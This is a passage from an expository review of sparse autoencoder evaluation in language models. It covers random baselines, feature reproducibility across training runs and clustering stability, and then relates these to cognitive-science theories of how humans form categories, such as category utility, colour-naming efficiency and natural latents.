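- *probing*: how accurately the best single feature detects a concept, such as the language of a text, where guessing would again give 0.5;
- *editing*: whether changing feature activations can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French.

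For BatchTopK with an L0 of 160, the scores on three of these tests were:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The version whose directions stayed near their random starting values scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, so these tests can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

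I think the conclusion about the tests is right, but the evidence that random features do equally well is weaker than the headline numbers make it look. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. The baseline whose directions could move came close on interpretability and editing, while the one with fixed directions came close on probing.

A minimum similarity of 0.8 also lets a feature move a long way during training. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a feature can meet this limit and still have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training could turn a "near-random" feature a long way towards a concept. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of at most 0.31 with a perpendicular direction, explained variance fell to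 0.69 and the probing score to 0.64. The editing score fell only to 0.68, so that result is harder to attribute to features moving during training.

The encoder determines which texts activate a feature, and the interpretability score depends on those texts. Both versions with restricted directions still had freely trained encoders, so the version with a random encoder is the fairer test of whether random features are easy to describe. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

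Probing tests pick the best of tens of thousands of features for each concept, so some will do well by chance. We can also learn little about the rest of the dictionary from the best feature's score.

Across three settings (two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B), the fully trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance than restricted ones in all 30 comparisons. They did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. So reconstruction separated fully trained from restricted SAEs more reliably than probing and editing did, though those tests are supposed to measure meaning. Clearly beating all three baselines on a test would be better evidence for a new SAE design than a high score alone.

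### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the network instead of the dictionary. They trained SAEs on open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They then had a language model describe a sample of the features and tested how well each description identified the words that activated its feature.

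For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, but the gap was wider for small models. The feature descriptions scored near chance only in a control where each occurrence of a word, such as *cat*, received a new random vector.

The control suggests that the descriptions can pick up individual words. A random network still gives each word a fairly consistent representation, so an SAE can learn a feature for *cat*, and a language model can easily describe it. Heap and colleagues checked how many different words activated each feature. In the random networks, most features responded to one or a few words at every layer, whereas features in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract concepts.

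A feature for *cat* in a random network is real in the sense that the word occurs in the text and the network's activations record it, but it isn't evidence that the network has learned anything. This difference may not matter for sorting documents with an SAE, but it should matter to anyone who wants to explain how a model reasons. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every result with one from a randomised network and measuring how abstract the features are.

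### One concept per feature

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that researchers have kept adding tests without saying what they want from a dictionary. They propose that a good dictionary's features should match concepts one to one, with no missing concepts or dead features, and that few features should be active at once so that a person can follow an explanation.

In one test of whether a feature represents a single concept, a language model is given the feature's description and three texts that activate the feature weakly, moderately and strongly. The model has to put the texts in order of activation, which guessing would achieve one time in six. Zhang and Wang applied this and other tests to more than 600 SAEs. They looked separately at the features that contributed most to the total activation, because these matter most when someone uses an SAE to explain a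 model's output.

The top quarter of features by this measure scored 61.8%, and the rest scored 64.1%. Zhang and Wang did not find this small difference in two of the seven SAE designs. The result on duplication is stronger. In the typical SAE, features in the top quarter had, on average, 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average feature. A near-duplicate of a feature is another feature whose direction has a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own.

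In one pair of near-duplicates from an SAE trained on Pythia, the first feature responded to *the* and the second to possessives such as *their* and *whose*. Their directions had a similarity of 0.74, but the first was active on 316 words of the test text and the second on 57, with only seven words in common. Adding either direction to the network's activations made the same next word more likely. Zhang and Wang use the term *sharding* for cases like this, where several features write the same thing into the network in different contexts.

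Whether this counts as a split depends on the reference list, as with the separate features for commas and question marks. It is a split if the list has "determiner", the class that covers both *the* and *their*, but not if it lists articles and possessives separately. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that their ideal requires a set of concepts at a fixed level of detail.

### Do the same features return?

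An SAE starts from random weights. If its features are the network's own units, training another SAE from different random weights should produce the same features. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) by pairing the features of two SAEs so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if pairing by encoder and pairing by decoder gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

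Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. Two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for Pythia 160M shared 42%. The overlap fell as dictionaries grew and as more features were active at once, and rose with longer training.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of a match in each of the other dictionaries, this share would be 0.58⁸, or 1.3%. So some features must have matches far more often than others.

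Some features that don't reappear in another training run are still meaningful. On average, descriptions fitted these features less well, but many had good ones. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in a second SAE had a similarity of 0.10. Someone who trained only the second SAE would not have found it.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each feature returns. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on the same layer of GPT-2. For feature i of one SAE, with direction dᵢ, the reappearance rate is

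rᵢ = (1/95) Σₖ 1(maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, dⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾) ≥ 0.7)

where k runs over the other 95 SAEs and j over the features in each. They called a feature stable if its rate was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable. The average rate was about 0.75, much higher than Paulo and Belrose's overlap, but the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules differ.

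The stable features looked more like concepts. The word "phrase" appeared in 32.0% of their descriptions, compared with 4.1% for unstable features, while "substring" appeared in 11.3% and 38.9% respectively. GPT-5 could distinguish stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy using only the descriptions. Typical unstable features responded to punctuation or fragments of words, while stable ones responded to anything from a single word to a broad idea that many different words can express.

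Gerasimov and colleagues also switched off random sets of stable and unstable features, choosing four times as many unstable ones because these are active less often. Switching off the stable features still did far more harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

They then repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, although language models could still describe many of the features well. Measuring stability therefore revealed a problem that the interpretability scores in Heap and colleagues' experiment did not. This is the best evidence that stability reflects something a network has learned.

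### What unstable features have in common

The unstable features from different runs tend to lie in the same part of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features described those of a second SAE almost as well as the second SAE's own main directions did.

In an artificial example, 80 features had unrelated directions in 32 dimensions, and 20 more all lay in a single plane. SAEs with different random starts recovered the 80 almost every time. They also recovered the plane, but the individual directions of the other 20 features had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, because they could rotate within the plane much as factors can in factor analysis.

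It is less clear how much of the instability in GPT-2 this explains. The unstable features there span roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, as measured by effective rank, so the region they share is not small. Gerasimov and colleagues say their evidence supports one possible mechanism but does not prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

The share of stable features depends on the SAE design as well as the network:

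| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 4% |

Among the TopK dictionaries, better reconstruction came with fewer stable features, so choosing L0 by reconstruction would give less repeatable features. The oldest design, with a sparsity penalty, was the most stable and reconstructed worst. But stability and reconstruction don't have to conflict. JumpReLU explained as much variance as the larger TopK setting with a third as many unstable features. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a new dictionary from the features that appeared most often across runs, and after a little further training it reconstructed about as well as an ordinary one.

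Analysts can also raise stability by discarding most of the dictionary. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on the SAE's weights. The share of live features that returned in other runs rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in the setting they examined most closely, the number of live features fell from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared features therefore rose much less than the share did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. They suspect that the penalty works mainly by choosing a smaller dictionary.

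### Predicting stability from one run

Few people have the compute to train 96 SAEs. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) asked whether stable features can be identified from a single run. They trained a classifier to separate features that reappeared in both of two other runs from those that reappeared in neither. The classifier used six simple statistics, including how often a feature is active, how strongly, and how much it contributes to the reconstruction.

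For TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M, the classifier ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% using frequency alone. The best single predictor was *crowding*, a feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, which scored 82%. A classifier trained on the smallest Pythia model worked almost as well on larger ones. It reached 77% on GPT-2 after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics.

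Crowded features were more stable than isolated ones, which surprised the researchers. They had expected every run to find an isolated direction easily, and a crowded region to leave room for many alternatives, as in the plane of 20 features. A crowded feature might have more chances to pass the similarity test by matching a neighbour of its true partner, so Lim and colleagues checked when the matched features were active. They concluded that the matches were genuine, because the activations of matched features had a typical correlation of 0.90, while a feature's activations had almost no correlation with those of its second-best match.

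This makes it easier to find features that will reappear in other runs, but they won't necessarily match a single concept. A feature with many similar neighbours may be one of several that each cover part of a concept, and all of them can reappear in every run.

Gerasimov and colleagues and Lim and colleagues tested only whether features return when the random start changes. Both groups trained every SAE on the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues say that this probably makes runs easier to match, and that they have not tested whether stability survives a different order.

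### Why a stable clustering can have the wrong K

Cluster analysts have long used stability to choose the number of clusters, and they have worked out what it measures. Let C and C′ be clusterings of two samples of n observations, each with K clusters. The instability is

Instab(K, n) = E[d(C, C′)]

where d is the share of points on which the two clusterings disagree, after matching their labels as well as possible. The analyst picks the K with the lowest instability, usually after correcting for the fact that it tends to rise with K.

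Suppose the data form three tight groups of equal size on a line, at positions 0, 2 and 10, and an analyst uses k-means to find two clusters. Joining the groups at 0 and 2 gives an average squared distance from the cluster centres of 0.67, while joining those at 2 and 10 gives 10.67. With a reasonable amount of data, k-means therefore joins the groups at 0 and 2 every time. The two-cluster result is perfectly stable, even though the data contain three groups.

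If the middle group moves from 2 to 5, joining it to either neighbour gives the same average squared distance, 4.17, so random variation in the sample determines which neighbour it joins. Two samples disagree half the time, and when they do, a third of the points change clusters, so the instability is 1/6 however large the samples are. There are still three groups, so K = 2 is as wrong as before. The only change is that the data are now symmetrical. If the middle group moves from 5 to 4.9, two clusters become stable once there are enough data.

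A clustering with too many clusters can be stable for the same reason. In the earlier example of two evenly spread groups, prediction strength rejected three clusters only because the groups were equally wide, so either might be split. If the left group were twice as wide, splitting it would reduce the squared distance four times as much as splitting the right one. Clustering any large sample into three would then split the left group near its middle, and prediction strength would accept three clusters.

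Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006) proved the general result in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*. Instability falls to zero as the sample grows if the quantity the algorithm minimises has a single lowest point for the whole population, but stays above zero if several points tie for lowest. The centres found in a large sample lie close to a best solution for the population, so when there is only one, all large samples lead to it. Real data rarely have the perfect symmetry that produces ties, so almost any K is stable with enough data. Ben-David and colleagues concluded that stability is poorly suited to choosing the number of clusters.

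The theorem assumes unlimited data and an algorithm that always finds the best solution. *Clustering Stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) explains why the method often works better in practice. In a finite sample, the boundaries between clusters shift slightly, and more points change sides if a boundary runs through a dense region. A clustering that splits a real group has such a boundary, so its instability tends to fall more slowly as the sample grows. This link has exceptions. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) constructed stable clusterings whose boundaries run through dense regions, though von Luxburg considers those examples artificial.

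Ordinary k-means also starts from random centres and can get stuck in a solution that isn't the best. With two well-separated groups and three centres, one group starts with two centres and usually keeps both. If the starting centres are chosen in a suitable way, each group is split in about half the runs, so the result is unstable even when splitting one of them would be clearly better. This instability can show that K is too large in cases where an optimiser that always found the best solution would split the same group every time and look stable.

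Like k-means with random starts, SAEs can give different results on different runs, which Paulo and Belrose attribute to the many solutions in which training can get stuck. By analogy with k-means, instability may be a sign that a dictionary has more features than the data can determine. But it would not reveal merged features. When a dictionary has room for only one of "dog" and "labrador", a mixture of the two has the lowest reconstruction error, so every well-trained run would return that mixture and it would count as perfectly stable.

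## Why should a good predictor share human categories at all?

A feature that mixes "dog" with "labrador" matches neither word, even if it is stable. Whether to expect a match depends on how people formed their categories. If people group things in order to predict them, a good predictor of the same things may well find the same groups. If human categories depend more on human eyes, habits and purposes, there is less reason to expect a match from a predictor that lacks these.

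### The level people name first

Most people who see a labrador say "dog" before "animal" or "labrador". Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) called this middle level *basic* in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*. They found that basic categories are the broadest whose members share many attributes and have similar shapes, and argued that these categories carry the most information.

To measure this they used cue validity, the probability that an object belongs to a category given one of its attributes. But every dog is an animal, so fur can never be better evidence for "dog" than for "animal", and this measure can't explain why people prefer the narrower word. In 1985 Mark Gluck and James Corter proposed *category utility*, which also rewards a category for what it reveals about its members:

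CU(c) = P(c) Σᵢ Σᵥ [P(i = v | c)² − P(i = v)²]

P(c) is the share of objects in category c, and P(i = v) is the probability that attribute i has the value v. The probabilities are squared because we assume that someone guesses each value as often as it occurs. The bracket, summed over values and attributes, is the number of extra correct guesses that knowing the category makes possible.

Here is an invented world with eight equally common kinds of thing:

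| Things | Breathes | Surface | Moves by | Front end | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| labrador, terrier | yes | fur | running | muzzle | large, small |
| eagle, robin | yes | feathers | flying | beak | large, small |
| estate car, city car | no | metal | rolling | bonnet | large, small |
| fishing boat, rowing boat | no | wood | floating | bow | large, small |

Someone who knows nothing about an object guesses 1.75 of its five attributes correctly on average: 0.5 for breathing, 0.5 for size and 0.25 for each of the other three.

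| Category | Share of objects | Correct guesses | Gain | Category utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 1/2 | 3.0 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| dog | 1/4 | 4.5 | 2.75 | **0.69** |
| labrador | 1/8 | 5.0 | 3.25 | 0.41 |

"Dog" best balances how much a person can infer about an object with how many objects the category covers. "Labrador" is more informative but covers few objects, while "animal" covers many but gives little information about each.

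The margin is narrow, though. If we delete the column for the front end, "animal" and "dog" tie at 0.5, but the border between dogs and birds stays where it was because fur still goes with running and feathers with flying. The list of attributes affects the level, and so the number of categories, K, much more than it affects the border.

Experience also affects which category is most useful. Suppose 95% of the things a dog breeder meets are dogs, half of them labradors, and the other kinds share the remainder equally. Learning that something is a dog now adds little to what the breeder would have guessed, so the utility of "dog" falls to 0.34, below the 0.41 for "labrador". Tanaka and Taylor (1991) found a similar shift in real experts. In their own field, experts used narrow names as often as basic ones and sorted objects into narrow categories just as fast. This is good evidence that the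 basic level depends partly on what a person knows, although the experts may also have noticed attributes that other people miss.

### Letting prediction set the number of categories

Category utility scores categories that already exist. John Anderson's rational model of 1991 also explains where they come from. The model takes in objects one at a time and puts each into an existing category or a new one. Before it considers the attributes of the next object, the probabilities are

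P(existing category k) = c nₖ / (1 − c + cn)

P(new category) = (1 − c) / (1 − c + cn)

where n is the number of objects so far, nₖ is the number in category k, and c is the probability that any two objects belong together. The model multiplies each probability by how well that category predicts the object's attributes, and picks the highest result. With c = 0.5 and nine objects in a single category, the tenth starts a new category only if its attributes are more than nine times as probable there.

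To predict an unseen attribute, the model averages over the categories:

P(attribute | object) = Σₖ P(k | object) P(attribute | k)

The model does not fix the number of categories, K, in advance. *Rational Approximations to Category Learning* (2010) connects the model with nonparametric Bayesian statistics. The model's prior is that of a Dirichlet process mixture with α = (1 − c)/c, so K tends to grow with experience. Such mixtures produce tiny surplus clusters, but these matter less here because the categories are meant to predict attributes.

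The same paper found that a very crude approximation, which tracks only one grouping as objects arrive, describes human inferences well. A learner like this can't reconsider early decisions, so two people who see the same objects in different orders may form different categories. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) reports that a newer theory explains classic experiments at least as well as Anderson's model and several others.

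These models give the most direct reason to expect agreement between people and machines. In *Is human cognition adaptive?* (published online in 2011), Anderson wrote that such predictions follow from the statistical structure of the environment, with no need to assume a particular structure for the mind. But classic experiments often use artificial objects that differ in only a few attributes. The experimenter has therefore already decided which attributes count, and outside the laboratory this is the hardest part of the problem.

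### Colour words as compression

Colour is a better test, because researchers have data on colour words in many languages and a standard model of how people see colours. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) uses a survey in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips. It also uses similar data for American English.

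In their model, a speaker has a colour in mind and picks a word, and a listener infers the colour from the word. The speaker's meaning M is a small cloud of probability around the intended colour, which allows for imprecise perception. An efficient language minimises

I(M; W) − β I(W; Y)

where W is the word and Y is the colour. I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. The first term is the complexity of the vocabulary. Four equally common words with sharp borders have a complexity of 2 bits. The second term is accuracy, and β sets how much accuracy is worth. If accuracy were all that mattered, every chip would have its own word, so the price of complexity keeps K small.

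Zaslavsky and colleagues left out a fifth of the languages at a time, used the rest to estimate how often people need to mention each colour, and measured how far the left-out languages fell short of the optimum. The average shortfall was 0.18, while the surveyed languages range in complexity from about 0.8 to 2.7 bits. The shortfall was 0.70 under an older theory that measures complexity by the number of common colour words. The optimal vocabularies also resembled the real ones, and changing β alone reproduced much of the difference between languages. In *Information-theoretic efficiency and semantic variation* (2018), the same group added that optimal vocabularies, like real ones, have soft borders and leave large regions without a consistent name.

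This is strong evidence that colour words are efficient, but weaker evidence that efficiency explains why people have these words and not others. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) generated 800 artificial vocabularies with three to ten colour words. All were highly efficient, but 38% were clearly unlike any language in the survey, and these tended to be more efficient than the real languages. A predictor could therefore do better than people on this measure and still have categories that people would find strange.

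Carlsson and colleagues then simulated how a vocabulary might develop. Each pair of neural networks learned colour names from the previous pair, used them in a guessing game, and passed 300 examples to the next pair. When the simulation started with the strange vocabularies, their average dissimilarity to the nearest human language fell from 0.38 to 0.25, with no loss of efficiency. For three-word vocabularies, the theoretical optimum differs from real languages, and the simulation usually ended closer to the real languages. Human categories may therefore depend both on efficiency and on which efficient solution successive learners can easily reach.

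Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems*, offer evidence on the other side. They shifted each language's colour categories around the hue circle in 39 ways, and 93% of the real vocabularies were more efficient than all of their shifted copies. They also tested the alternative idea that natural categories are *convex*, meaning that any colour between two reds is also red. Only 13% of real vocabularies were more convex than all their shifted copies, so efficiency rules out many vocabularies that convexity allows. The two studies' results are compatible because shifted copies are easier to outperform than the alternatives Carlsson and colleagues used.

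The optimum also depends on what people need to talk about. In *When Efficient Communication Explains Convexity*, Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) varied these needs in small artificial worlds. When speakers needed every meaning equally often, more efficient vocabularies were also more convex, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.96. In a world where speakers mostly needed two meanings that lay far apart but referred to the same thing, the correlation was −0.95. A non-convex category could therefore be efficient for a predictor whose needs differ from people's.

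Speakers of one language can agree more on colour categories than on the words for them. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports that speakers of Hadzane, a language of Tanzania, named only 49% of 23 coloured tiles on average, and that a typical tile received about eight different names. Yet 74% of the groups of tiles that a speaker gave the same name fell within a single colour category known from other languages.

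### Do language models compress more than people?

Colour names look nearly optimal, but Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) conclude in *From Tokens to Thoughts* that everyday categories such as furniture, birds and clothing do not. They digitised three classic psychology studies from the 1970s, with 1,049 items in 34 categories and ratings of how typical each item is. They took embeddings (numerical representations) of these items from more than 40 language models of up to 72 billion parameters, and grouped the embeddings by k-means.

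The clusters agreed moderately well with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, an early model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Shani and colleagues had set K to the number of human categories, so the result shows that the models' embeddings contain similar groups, but not that a predictor would choose the same number of groups.

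The models did worse on typicality. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues compared people's typicality ratings with how similar each item's embedding was to the embedding of its category name. For most models, the correlation was below 0.2.

Their last comparison scored each grouping by

L = I(X; C) + β × D

The first term is the information, in bits, that a cluster label C gives about which item X someone means. D is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its cluster, and β is set to 1. The language models' clusters had a lower L than the human categories at every K tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep a less efficient but richer structure that may support flexible reasoning.

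The test favours the models too heavily to support that conclusion. It measures D in the models' own embeddings, and k-means is designed to minimise D. At the same K, human categories could hardly have had a lower D, even if people compressed the world perfectly by their own standards. The weight β = 1 is also hard to interpret, because doubling every embedding multiplies D by four. Zaslavsky and colleagues measured accuracy in a colour space based on human perception, which probably explains much of the apparent contradiction. A fairer comparison would also score both sets of categories using people's similarity judgments.

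*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) finds that language models from five families end their training close to an optimal compression of their data, and that how close a model comes predicts its benchmark results. Shani and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant correlation between L and a standard benchmark. The two results are compatible because *Learning is Forgetting* measures what a network keeps in order to predict text, while Shani and colleagues measure how tightly everyday nouns cluster.

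### When two predictors must share a variable

Experiments on particular models can't show whether every good predictor must have certain concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about this. They imagine two predictors, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of everything they might observe in two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the link between the parts with a latent variable, one that neither of them observes directly. Alice's latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

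- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: either part alone is enough to determine Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

In a gas at equilibrium, anyone can estimate the temperature closely from either of two well-separated regions. Once the temperature is known, observing the molecules in one region gives almost no further information about those in the other.

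If Alice's latent Λ is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob could use that also satisfies mediation. Bob's latent must contain all the information that X₁ gives about X₂, and this includes Λ because X₁ and X₂ each determine it. Conversely, Alice can be sure of a translation only if X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ, because Bob could use either one as his latent.

This means Bob may split Alice's categories but can't merge them. If Alice's latent distinguishes dogs from birds, Bob may distinguish labradors, terriers, eagles and robins, and Alice can recover "dog" by joining two of Bob's categories. Bob can't have a single category that covers some dogs and some birds, because that category wouldn't determine Alice's. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

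Even then, Alice and Bob may describe the same information in different units. Verbal and numerical ability would satisfy the theorem, but so would the rotated pair, general ability and the contrast between verbal and numerical ability. The theorem therefore doesn't solve the rotation problem of factor analysis.

These conditions often fail. A given pair of observations may not have a natural latent, and most factors in psychology are not natural for individual tests. In the earlier example, vocabulary and reading scores are independent given verbal ability, so mediation holds. But each test accounts for only 64% of the variance in verbal ability, so redundancy fails.

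The theorem tolerates small errors. If mediation holds exactly and either part alone leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Λ, Bob's latent leaves at most 2ε bits. Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin of unknown bias. Two batches of 1,000 flips nearly always have the same majority result, and ε is 0.058 bits, so the bound is about 0.12 bits. But the guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. Suppose two species are equally common and a photograph of either half of an animal identifies the species with 95% confidence. Then ε is 0.29 bits and the bound is 0.57 bits, which is more than half of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the species.

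The hardest assumption to meet in practice may be that both predictors agree about the same observations. A person sees, hears and touches dogs, while a text-only language model is trained only on text about them. The theorem applies to whatever both can predict equally well, but it does not specify which pairs of observations matter.

### The ugly duckling

In 1969 Satosi Watanabe proved that, without some preference among attributes, no grouping is better than any other. The argument counts every possible attribute, including combinations such as "is grey or has a long neck". With n objects, there is one attribute for each possible set of objects that could have it. Any two objects are together in exactly

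2ⁿ⁻²

of these sets. For two swans A and B and a duckling D, this number is 2. The sets {A, B} and {A, B, D} contain both swans, and the sets {A, D} and {A, B, D} contain swan A and the duckling. By this count, the duckling resembles a swan as much as the swans resemble each other.

Which attributes look simple depends on the vocabulary we start with, so counting only simple attributes doesn't give a neutral measure of similarity. Suppose swan A is white with a ring on its leg, swan B is white without a ring, and the duckling is grey with a ring. If we count colour and ring, the duckling matches A on one attribute and B on none. Now replace "ringed" with "white and ringed, or grey and unringed". From colour and this new attribute, we can still work out whether each bird has a ring, but the duckling now matches B on one attribute and A on none.

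Every method for learning units therefore has weights, whether or not anyone chose them. K-means gives more weight to variables with a larger spread, and the usual loss for a topic model gives every word in a document the same weight. People's weights come partly from their senses. They also come from culture and purposes, which is why some hold that an analyst's aim defines a cluster.

The theorem does not take into account how attributes occur together in the world, so it does not imply that all groupings are equally useful for prediction. Rosch and Mervis argued that natural categories tend to reflect these correlations. Feathers, beaks and wings usually occur together, so a learner who attends to any one of them will pick out mostly the same animals. In the invented world of dogs, birds, cars and boats, deleting an attribute left the boundaries between groups in place but changed which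 level of category scored best. So people and machines that weight attributes differently may well agree on the boundaries but disagree on how many of them should separate categories.

### If the data or the costs change

The accounts make different predictions about what would change people's categories:

| Account | People meet different things | Some mistakes become more costly |
|---|---|---|
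| Category utility | the preferred level can move, as with the dog breeder | no change, unless people give some attributes more weight |
| Rational model | more varied experience creates more categories | the same categories, but different decisions |
| Efficient naming | common topics get finer words | finer words where mistakes matter |
| Natural latents | no change if each value of the latent still implies the same observations | no change |
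| Ugly duckling theorem | no prediction without weights | new weights can justify new groups |

Imel and Zaslavsky cite a 2016 study by Terry Regier and colleagues, which found that languages in cold regions are less likely to use one word for both snow and ice. This fits the idea that languages name things efficiently. But people in cold places talk about snow more often, and confusing it with ice also does them more harm, so the finding doesn't separate the two effects.

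Suppose two equally common mushroom species look almost the same, but one is poisonous. For a speaker who can tell them apart, using two words instead of one adds 1 bit of complexity. Whether the split is worthwhile depends on Y, the thing the listener needs to know, and β, the weight given to information about Y relative to complexity. If Y is the mushroom's appearance and the extra word provides only 0.01 bits about it, the split is worthwhile only when β exceeds 100. If Y is whether the mushroom is safe to eat, the extra word provides a full bit, and the split is worthwhile as soon as β exceeds 1. Fitting a mixture model to the mushrooms' appearance would give the same number of clusters, K, whether or not one species was poisonous.

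Researchers could test this by showing people two similar-looking kinds of object equally often, and paying some participants much more than others for telling the two kinds apart. On the rational model, both groups should form the same categories, and the highly paid participants should differ only in choosing more cautiously. The efficient-naming account predicts that the highly paid participants will be more likely to invent a second word.
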